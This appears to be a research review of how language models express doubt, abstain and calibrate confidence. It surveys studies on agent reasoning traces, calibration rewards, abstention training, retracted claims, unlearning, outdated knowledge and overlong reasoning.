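The researchers analyzed the reasoning in 626 traces from the 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked where an agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, observed evidence, made a judgment, revised a belief or committed to an answer. It then linked the steps that depended on one another. In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence that it never used. In 26%, the agent revised a hypothesis after observing evidence against it, and in 71% it never revised a hypothesis.

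| Share of traces (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that runs more tests has more chances to leave a result unused. Claude had the highest rate of unused evidence, but it was also the most successful model, tended to make the most tool calls and revised its hypotheses most often.

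The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which no evidence contradicted the hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often agents gave up a refuted hypothesis. The rate of unresolved contradictions better indicates how often they held on to one. For Claude, this rate was lower than the rate of revision, which is less bleak than the headline figures suggest.

The annotation may also overstate how much evidence goes unused. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the annotations they checked. But a result counts as unused when the annotating model does not link it to a later step, and checking the existing links is a weak test of whether the model missed any.

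In one clear failure, Claude proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three, so Claude wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the same ester as its final answer.

The excuse could have been right in another case. Karpf and colleagues point out that a failed experiment may refute a hypothesis or reveal a factor that nobody had modeled, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. Claude was wrong to choose the convenient explanation without testing it. It could, for example, have simulated a compound whose spectrum it already knew.

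Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents could benefit from the record of an earlier successful run, by placing part of it in their context and letting them continue from there. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps were enough to improve results. In ion identification and structure determination, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which left little reasoning to do. A partial record of good research therefore didn't teach the agents to finish these tasks, at least when they read it in a prompt.

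Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models on the reasoning itself. Karpf and colleagues go further and attribute the problem to a lack of training data that shows discarded ideas and changes of mind. Bisht and colleagues make a similar argument, citing a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which models extended known results but missed anomalies that should have led them to drop a hypothesis. These findings are consistent with a gap in the training data, but none of the studies added the missing data to test whether behavior improved. We would expect much the same failures if training rewarded only the final answer. The three models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested are also older than the current generation, so the rates may have changed.

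### Open problems

Models abstain best when a question is well known for having no answer. The best models had almost perfect recall on an AbstentionBench set of questions about future events and unsolved problems. Another of its sets consists entirely of unsolved problems, though some may since have been solved. A model can recognize such a problem because many texts in its training data describe it as open. Zyskind's questions from new papers had not been described this way, and GPT-6 Astra seldom said plainly that nobody had studied them.

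An attempt to solve an open problem is harder to judge than a description of its status. A complete search can settle a Countdown puzzle, but when a system reports "no solution found" for an open conjecture, it is describing only its own search, so the report's value depends on what the system tried.

A list of successes can omit most of the evidence about how a model handles uncertainty. Suppose a developer gives a model 4,000 open problems and publishes its progress on 400 of them. The list doesn't show what the model did with the other 3,600. It could have said that it was stuck, or written false proofs that someone later filtered out. Saying it was stuck would be good evidence of productive uncertainty and writing false proofs would be evidence against it, but the published count would be 400 either way.

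None of these abstention tests would reward a model for describing a failed attempt well. Under AbstentionBench's judging instructions, an abstention should ideally point to the source of the uncertainty, but doing so earns no extra credit. UtilityBench gives every appropriate refusal the same 1 point.

The annotated traces from Ríos-García and colleagues come closer, because they record which hypotheses an agent tested and which contradictions it left unresolved. A grader could compare that record with the agent's final report. In a good report on the spectrum task, the agent would have said that the isopropyl ester fits most of the data but predicts six hydrogen atoms where the spectrum shows three, and would have proposed a test of whether the simulation was at fault. The task was to give a single structure, so an agent had no reason to write such a report.

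## Which training examples and rewards change expressed doubt

Developers could teach a model to write such a report by changing its training examples or its rewards. Process records are only one kind of example, so it helps to know which examples shape the doubt models express now.

### Where models get their expressions of confidence

A model's stated confidence could depend on training text about the subject or on training text about stating confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, try to separate the two with a method called TracVC, which needs models whose training text is public. A model answers a question, such as who escaped from Alcatraz, and then gives the probability that its answer is correct. A keyword search finds the ten training passages that best match the question and answer, and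 the ten that best match the request for a probability and the model's reply.

TracVC then estimates each passage's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights with the direction in which training on the question, answer and stated probability would push them. The closer the two directions, the higher the passage's score. The researchers compare every content passage with every confidence passage, which gives 100 pairs per question. They then divide the number of pairs in which the content passage scores higher by the number in which it scores lower.

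This ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B. Content passages therefore won about 59%, 54% and 44% of the pairs. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. That would support the objection that models copy authors' doubt instead of expressing their own.

The evidence for this is thin. When the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (1.41, 1.17 and 0.75). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratio depends little on whether the model said 0.3 or 0.9. For OLMo2-13B, content passages had the higher average influence, even though they had less influence in most pairs. The study didn't measure calibration, so we don't know whether a low ratio goes with overconfidence.

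Kinds of writing also differ in how they express doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted percentages and expressions of doubt or certainty in news, arXiv papers, Reddit comments and books. "100%" was especially common in news, often in quotations from people who were certain, and "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers. The paper then ranked the expressions by how often they appeared in each type of text and in the output of six commercial models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.33 and 0.53 for every pairing of a model with a type of text.

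This is a moderate match, but any two large samples of English would probably show some agreement, because "probably" is a common word. Ulmer and colleagues also couldn't check whether the models had trained on these texts. Their experiment with roles is more informative about what hedges mean. They asked the models the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, while in a neutral setting they often didn't, even though their knowledge was the same in both.

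People's hedges can be misleading too. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) examined Stack Exchange posts in a popular pretraining dataset. Hedges such as "It could be" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions, while expressions of certainty appeared 104 times in answers and 280 times in questions. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who answered often used "I think" to correct someone politely. Code reviews and proof discussions probably contain much of the same politeness, so a model trained on them could learn to hedge when it corrects someone, whether or not it is unsure.

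Later training can also favor confident wording. In three of the four instruction datasets that Ulmer and colleagues sampled, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it, though many were ambiguous. They also cite a 2024 finding that reward models, which score responses during RL, rated hedged statements lower than plain ones. A model could therefore learn to hedge from process records and then lose the habit during later training.

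### Rewriting a few examples

TracVC only estimates influence, but Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, changed the training examples and retrained the models. They chose which examples to change using *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. The calculation combines the direction in which the example moves the weights, how sharply moving them that way would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and how much the change in weights affects the behavior.

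Luo and colleagues ranked 64,000 SFT examples by their estimated influence on abstention on 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They took 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the list. One response from the top declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In an example from the bottom, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them.

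The researchers tried four changes on each group. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, replaced the responses with generic refusals, or replaced them with agreeable replies such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order.

Deleting training examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked better, as agreeable replies made the models abstain less and refusals made them abstain more. The table shows abstention recall, in percent, after the researchers replaced 1,600 responses with refusals.

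| Model | No change | Random examples | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples raised recall by 7 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 5 points for random ones. The effect grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200.

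The models also abstained more often when they shouldn't have. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the bottom group lowered precision from 77% to 68%. Across all four models, the share of questions on which the model rightly chose to answer or abstain changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so the models mostly abstained more often and hardly improved at choosing when to do so. Luo and colleagues instead emphasize that F1, which combines precision and recall, improved.

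### What this implies for adding process records

Doubling an example's weight has much the same effect as including it twice, so the experiment gives reason to doubt that more text of a relevant kind would change abstention by itself. Process records would add new content, though, so the experiment doesn't test them directly. It also covers only SFT on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and adding billions of tokens of notebooks to pretraining could produce a different result.

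The content of the response seems to matter more than the amount of text. A debugging log that ends in a fix is another example of a problem followed by a solution, however many failed attempts it includes. To teach abstention, a developer could end the log where the programmer had two possible causes and no test to distinguish them, then train the model to respond that the cause is unknown and name the missing test.

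The choice of which examples to rewrite also matters, since rewriting random ones did so little. Developers could look for questions where a model's current training data encourages guessing, and use process records to write better responses to them. Calculating influence for a large model takes a lot of compute, but Luo and colleagues found that a ranking from OLMo2-1B generally still worked much better than random selection for the other three models.

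Their generic refusals show the limits of rewriting without such records. One is a statement that the model cannot verify the question's premises. That would fit almost any question, so it doesn't tell the user what is missing.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RL offers a way to teach calibration without examples of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), scores both:

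reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of 0.27. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average when the model states p as its confidence, and less when it states anything else. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

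If the reward were for calibration alone, a model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. RLCR also rewards correctness, so nonsense gets 0, while an honest model with probability p of being right averages p². The choice of the Brier score matters because with log loss, an honest model with a 20% chance of being right would average −0.30, less than the 0 it would get for nonsense.

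Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only correct answers, reached 63.0% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) reached 62.1% with an ECE of 0.03.

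RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence. Prompting the ordinary RL model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis. Training on text that discusses doubt may therefore improve calibration less than rewarding accurate confidence does.

RLCR doesn't teach abstention. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right can earn 0.01 on average. The model therefore gets the most reward by always guessing and stating a low confidence when it is unsure, and someone else has to decide when the confidence is too low to use the answer.

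### Rewarding a useful refusal

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward abstention together with an explanation. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, without defining y. A good reply is "I don't know", with an explanation that y is undefined.

In one study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 4,600 examples and then trained with RL on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining the problem with the question earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1 point.

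The table compares Abstain-R1 with alternatives on the researchers' own test. All figures are percentages. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and correctly explained why.

| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | False refusals | Abstention recall | Abstained and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
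| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for false refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Abstain-R1's training raised abstention recall by nearly 59 points and false refusals by less than 2. This is a much better tradeoff than rewriting achieved, and the model usually identified what was wrong with the question. But giving the original model five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced much of the same gain, so it could already recognize many of these questions. Abstain-R1 was also 10 points less accurate on answerable questions than a model trained without unanswerable ones, a loss that doesn't show up when Abstain-R1 is compared only with the original model.

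When a question has an answer that the model can't find, the reward gives 0 for a wrong guess but deducts a point for an honest "I don't know". Abstain-R1 therefore learns to spot defective questions, but not to abstain when a sound question is too hard for it. This is a flaw for research use, because a mathematician asking about a hard but well-posed conjecture needs the model to abstain if it can't find the answer.

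### Learning from the model's own mistakes

SFT can also teach calibration if the examples show a model which of its answers were right. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. The data covered seven tasks and included questions asking whether an answer was correct. For tasks with open answers, the paper measured confidence by the probability the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked if its answer was right.

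| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RL | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The starting model had already been through RL. Xie and colleagues argue that this RL made it overconfident by concentrating probability on whatever earned a reward, and that SFT corrected this by training the model to match the frequencies in the data. Their table clearly shows the improvement after SFT, but it is weaker evidence that RL caused the overconfidence, because they didn't test the model before its original RL. Further RL slightly lowered ECE, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. These results don't support their summary that both RL and DPO degraded confidence, though SFT did much better than either.

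The improvement helped the model decide when to look things up. Xie and colleagues let it look up documents for trivia questions when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because the model was nearly always very sure or very unsure. After SFT, the model could get 95% of the accuracy gain from lookups by using them on 58% of questions.

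*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between dead ends and calibration. Its method, EpiCaR, has a model attempt mathematics problems several times, then trains it to imitate the correct attempts. It also trains the model to judge every attempt, right or wrong, by answering "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The researchers repeat this process three times and compare EpiCaR with STaR, an earlier method that trains only on correct attempts.

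| Model | Accuracy, STaR → EpiCaR (%) | ECE, STaR → EpiCaR | AUROC, STaR → EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5 → 3.3 | 0.838 → 0.871 | 0.491 → 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.4 → 8.6 | 0.382 → 0.108 | 0.562 → 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5 → 14.4 | 0.494 → 0.415 | 0.570 → 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 38.2 → 42.3 | 0.124 → 0.297 | 0.430 → 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 43.2 → 43.5 | 0.273 → 0.137 | 0.765 → 0.835 |
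| Qwen-3-8B | 49.5 → 49.8 | 0.179 → 0.131 | 0.710 → 0.797 |

Llama-3-3B's ECE dropped sharply, but the model mainly learned that it is usually wrong. It fails more than nine times in ten, and its AUROC is barely above chance. A constant forecast of 8.6% would have had a better Brier score (0.08) than the model did (0.10). The two larger Qwen models learned to tell their good attempts from their bad ones.

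EpiCaR adds both failed attempts and practice in judging correctness, so the comparison with STaR can't show how much the failures contributed. But the practice needs failures, because a model trained to judge only correct attempts could always answer "yes". The model also never has to imitate the failed attempts. Developers could use abandoned experiments in a notebook the same way, by giving the model the experiment to read and training it to predict the outcome.

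### How these methods compare with process records

The evidence for direct training is much stronger than the evidence for training on process records. Damani and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary RL on the same model and questions, and Xie and colleagues compared three training methods on the same data. No study has run a similarly controlled comparison with real drafts or notebooks and measured calibration.

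Transfer to unfamiliar material is weaker, and there are no results of this kind for process records.

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, trained on HotpotQA | Six other datasets | ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 after ordinary RL |
| Abstain-R1 | Abstain-QA, a separate test | Recall up from 30.0% to 40.1%, false refusals from 15.3% to 16.8% |
| EpiCaR, Qwen-3-8B | School mathematics | AUROC up from 0.654 to 0.722, but ECE worse, from 0.215 to 0.364 |
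| Influence-guided rewriting | Questions with missing context | No consistent advantage over rewriting random examples |
| SFT by Xie and colleagues | The seven tasks it was trained on | Transfer not tested |

An ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. EpiCaR's mixed result suggests that a model can still distinguish better answers from worse ones on a new subject while misestimating how often it is right. A developer could partly fix this by using a few questions with known answers from the new subject to adjust the model's confidence.

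Training a model to imitate written doubt may improve its calibration on other subjects but make it less accurate. In a version of RLCR for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18 compared with RLCR alone, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the SFT made the model forget other skills. Process records turned into SFT examples could have the same effect. Xie and colleagues avoided a similar loss by training the model on its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, which raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%. Training on the original solutions cut it to 83.1%.

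Process records already exist, but someone has to find them, connect attempts with outcomes and remove misleading labels. Direct methods can generate their own attempts, but RLCR and EpiCaR need questions with answers that a program can check, and Abstain-R1 also needs a reference explanation for each unanswerable question. These answers are easy to get for school mathematics but don't exist for open research problems.

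Old research records contain questions that were open at the time and have since been settled. A developer could use the Brier score to reward a model for predicting the next result in an old notebook. This would train the model on real research uncertainty without requiring it to copy the experimenter's hedges, as long as the result wasn't already in its training data.

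## Costs: retracted claims, outdated doubt, longer answers and private records

Usable histories are scarce, search traces can hurt accuracy, and abstention training can add false refusals. Training on old records would also have costs because they contain claims later withdrawn, doubts since settled, faulty code and private remarks. Researchers have measured several of these problems in models trained on ordinary text or AI reasoning traces, but they are only expected in models trained on lab notebooks or drafts.

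### Retracted claims

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023. The articles had attracted a lot of attention online, and the models' training data ran to at least mid-2024, so the models had a good chance of learning about the retractions. GPT-OSS-120B said that 82% of the articles had not been retracted, Gemma 3 said 84% and DeepSeek R1 said 88%. When a model did recognize a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

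The models seldom made the opposite mistake of flagging sound articles. Given the full text of 34,070 sound articles, they produced 55 false alarms and 48,977 correct answers. They gave no usable answer in another 46,968 cases, so the error rate of 0.11% covers only about half of the attempts. Given only titles and abstracts, they produced 28 false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when retractions are rare. If 10 articles in 10,000 had been retracted, a model with these error rates would flag one or two of them, along with about six sound ones.

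The prompt allowed only yes or no, so the test can't show whether the models would have admitted that they didn't know. Many of their explanations said that the text contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they searched the prompt rather than what they had learned. But all three recognized the same 14 retractions, and independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average, so the models had learned something.

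Part of the problem is probably that the claim and its retraction are in separate documents. A journal publishes an article and, months or years later, a short notice on another page. Archived copies and Wikipedia articles may never mention the notice. Training on the article makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, and training on the notice makes it more likely to write "retracted" after the article's title, but neither document teaches it to mention the retraction when a user asks about the claim in other words. Process records could add to the problem. For example, a program that converts the Polymath8 log to plain text could drop the strikethrough from a retracted value and keep the number.

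A developer could join the article and its retraction notice into one training text. Thelwall's comparison set included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models were given the full text, they recognized the retractions in eight of nine cases. So models use a label when it is in the text they are given. But if the notice comes after the article, the model is still trained to predict the claim as though it were sound. The developer could put the notice first, or keep the original order and mask the claim so that the model isn't trained to predict it. Nobody has tested whether either method helps when a user's question doesn't include the label.

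Using models to find the bad papers doesn't look promising. When Thelwall prompted models to check whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, the answer was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of articles, depending on the model and the journal. He checked some of these claims in 30 articles and found only two plausible cases, apart from minor slips.

### Removing a claim after training

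Developers can also try to make a trained model forget a claim, which researchers call *unlearning*. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on claims from papers in a public training corpus, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals had since retracted. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about each claim, trained a model to forget the answers in one set, and tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claim itself, it should do badly on both sets.

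The basic training loss is

L = log P(old answer | question to forget) − λ · log P(answer | question to retain)

Lowering L makes the old answer less probable and keeps the other answers probable, and λ sets the balance between these two effects. Gradient difference uses this loss directly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the old answer as a rejected response. The version in the table also trains on questions whose answers the model should retain. The figures are the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, followed by the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

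| Model and method | Questions used for forgetting | Reworded questions | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 88 | 85 | 87 | 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45 | 78 | 86 | 59 |
| OLMo, NPO | 63 | 75 | 69 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85 | 76 | 84 | 65 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama, NPO | 33 | 13 | 66 | 51 |

Gradient difference mostly suppressed the answers to the questions it trained on. NPO's effect spread to the reworded questions in Llama, but it also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 14 points and removed some of its knowledge of other papers. A score of 13% is also suspiciously low, because the questions included true/false and multiple-choice ones that a model could often guess. Llama may have learned to avoid the right answer without forgetting the claim.

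Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting barely transfers between the two sets, though this depends partly on which set they trained the model on. When they trained OLMo on the second set with gradient difference, its score on the first fell from 88% to 55%, and its score on claims from cited papers fell from 87% to 68%.

Training on process records should teach a model that someone made a retracted claim and why the claim failed. A model that retains no trace of the claim can't warn a user who has just read the paper.

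### Superseded code

Bug fixes also tend to appear only in a later version of the file. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared The Stack v2, a dataset of 583 million file versions, with the histories of most public open-source projects. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and commit messages suggested that about 17% of those updates, or roughly 3% of the dataset, fixed a bug. A smaller, cleaned edition still had 19,944 files with publicly known security flaws that a later version fixed.

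They didn't test whether the old files lead to faulty output. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Model See, Model Do?*, using 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects. For each one, they checked whether The Stack v2 contained the bug, the fix, both or neither. They then gave models trained on that dataset the code before the faulty line and had them continue it five times.

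The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix in all four groups, and most often when the dataset contained only the bug. Including only the fix helped little. The StarCoder2 models reproduced the bug about as often when the data contained both versions as when it contained only the bug. So a correction elsewhere in the training data seems to do little to cancel an error.

This is an association, and the groups differ in other ways. Bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had survived for more than 14,000 commits on average, compared with about 4,700 for bugs where neither version appeared, so they may have been harder to notice. The models also wrote bugs that weren't in the dataset, probably because programmers commonly make such mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that 44% of the bugs models introduced into error-prone code were identical to the historical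 ones, but the models could have copied them or made the same natural mistake. There is even less evidence for other kinds of flaw. The review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) lists two papers that link training code to the robustness of output and one that links it to maintainability, and the maintainability link is only the researchers' interpretation.

The models in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study had some information about which line was right. When the researchers scored each version by its least probable token, the fix scored higher than the bug in 68–79% of pairs, including pairs where the dataset contained only the bug. Ordinary text generation didn't use this information.

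Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files with their fixed versions. This would suit a dataset of final versions only, but it would delete the record of how the code was revised. A developer who wants to keep that record could put the old code, the reason for the change and the fix in one example, and mask the faulty lines.

### Outdated doubt

An honest notebook entry can be misleading a few years later. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. Howlett correctly wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (*Scientific American*, 12 August 2026) that the hypothesis was still unproved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

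The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Golden (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement.

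Suppose someone proves the Riemann hypothesis. Older text will still call it open, and many papers will still state theorems "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", even though those theorems would then hold unconditionally. If a model's training data has 9,900 passages that call the hypothesis open and 100 that call it proved, log loss pushes the model to write "open" 99% of the time when nothing in the context indicates the date. The model would match the frequencies in its training text but usually be wrong about whether the hypothesis has been proved.

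It is unknown how much old notebooks would add to this problem, but a related study examines which year models treat as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates that year from the verb tenses a model predicts after openings such as "In 2019 there". Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. It also shifted when the mix of training data changed between stages. A large batch of old notebooks could therefore move the estimate to an earlier year, although nobody has tried this.

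The simplest remedy is to begin each entry with its date, so that a model can learn that "open" belongs to text from before November 2026. *TiMoE* (2025) goes further by training separate parts of a model on text from different periods and switching off the parts trained on text later than the question's date. This keeps later knowledge out of answers about the past, which would be useful for testing forecasts on old notebooks, but it doesn't by itself make a model prefer the latest information when sources disagree.

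An outcome label could record when and how a question was settled. But if the label comes before the notebook entry, the model no longer has to predict the result before seeing it, which was the main reason to use the notebook. The date should come first and the outcome last. Labels also go out of date. A label of "still open" written in October 2026 was wrong by the end of November, so each label needs its own date, and a model should look up the current status when the answer matters.

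### Longer answers

A model that learns to write second thoughts writes more text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. On graph problems, however, *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models seldom continued for long after reaching the correct answer, but spent much of the trace checking earlier steps.

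Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether the training data causes the extra length. They took correct reasoning traces that kept returning to the answer and cut them off at its first, second and later appearances, up to the sixth. This gave six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection, each trimmed to 28 million tokens. Models trained on more reflection wrote longer answers. Those trained on the most reflection were also about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the least, although their training set covered only about half as many problems.

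Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, while reflecting on those answers added only 0.3 points. In a separate analysis of eight existing reasoning models, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. So training on reflection can help even if most of the reflection in a model's output doesn't improve its answers. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy and length, but not calibration or abstention.

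In extreme cases, a model gets stuck repeating itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. When models always chose the most likely next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to competition problems, while the larger model whose traces it was trained on looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones.

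Their explanation is that going back is easier to learn than making progress. Suppose the larger model goes back with probability p and otherwise takes the one step that makes progress. If the smaller model can't tell that step from n − 1 others, log loss leads it to these probabilities:

P(go back) = p

P(each possible step forward) = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five steps forward has a probability of 0.14. A model that always takes the most likely action will therefore go back every time, even though the model it learned from moved forward 70% of the time. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still gave longer answers than the larger model. Research logs could have the same effect, because in any field "let me check that again" is easier to imitate than the next useful idea.

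Extra reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer it has already reached. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harm from wordiness, which ranged from about 5 to 18 needless statements per trace in models that handle images and text. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that wrong traces contained more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of the same length. Repeated doubt in a trace is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, and deleting all of it would remove that sign.

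Remedies for overlong reasoning have to distinguish repetition from exploration. Min and colleagues use a small model to detect when a reasoning step repeats the one before it. They then prompt the main model for a trial answer and stop the reasoning only if that answer is stable and has very high confidence. This cut token use by 26% with no loss of accuracy. A cruder method, which stops as soon as successive trial answers agree, lowered one model's accuracy from 82% to 23%. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead removes redundant reflections from traces before training on them. A developer could likewise edit process records to delete the fifth check of the same result and keep each distinct dead end.

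Doubt in the final answer affects its readers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. The effect also depends on how uncertainty is shown. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual tokens made users agree with the AI more often, while showing it for the whole answer made them less confident in their own decisions.

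But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites studies in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made users rely less on wrong suggestions, and well-judged uncertainty improved their performance. Hedging probably helps when it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Private records

The fullest accounts of how people work are often private, and AI developers have begun to buy them. In 2026 TechSpot, a technology news site, described a trade in the archives of failed startups, including Slack messages, emails, internal documents and source code. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, or at most about $10 million in total.

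The buyers are AI developers who want realistic material for training agents on office tasks, though the report doesn't name them. It mentions that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated workplaces for RL, not on archives.

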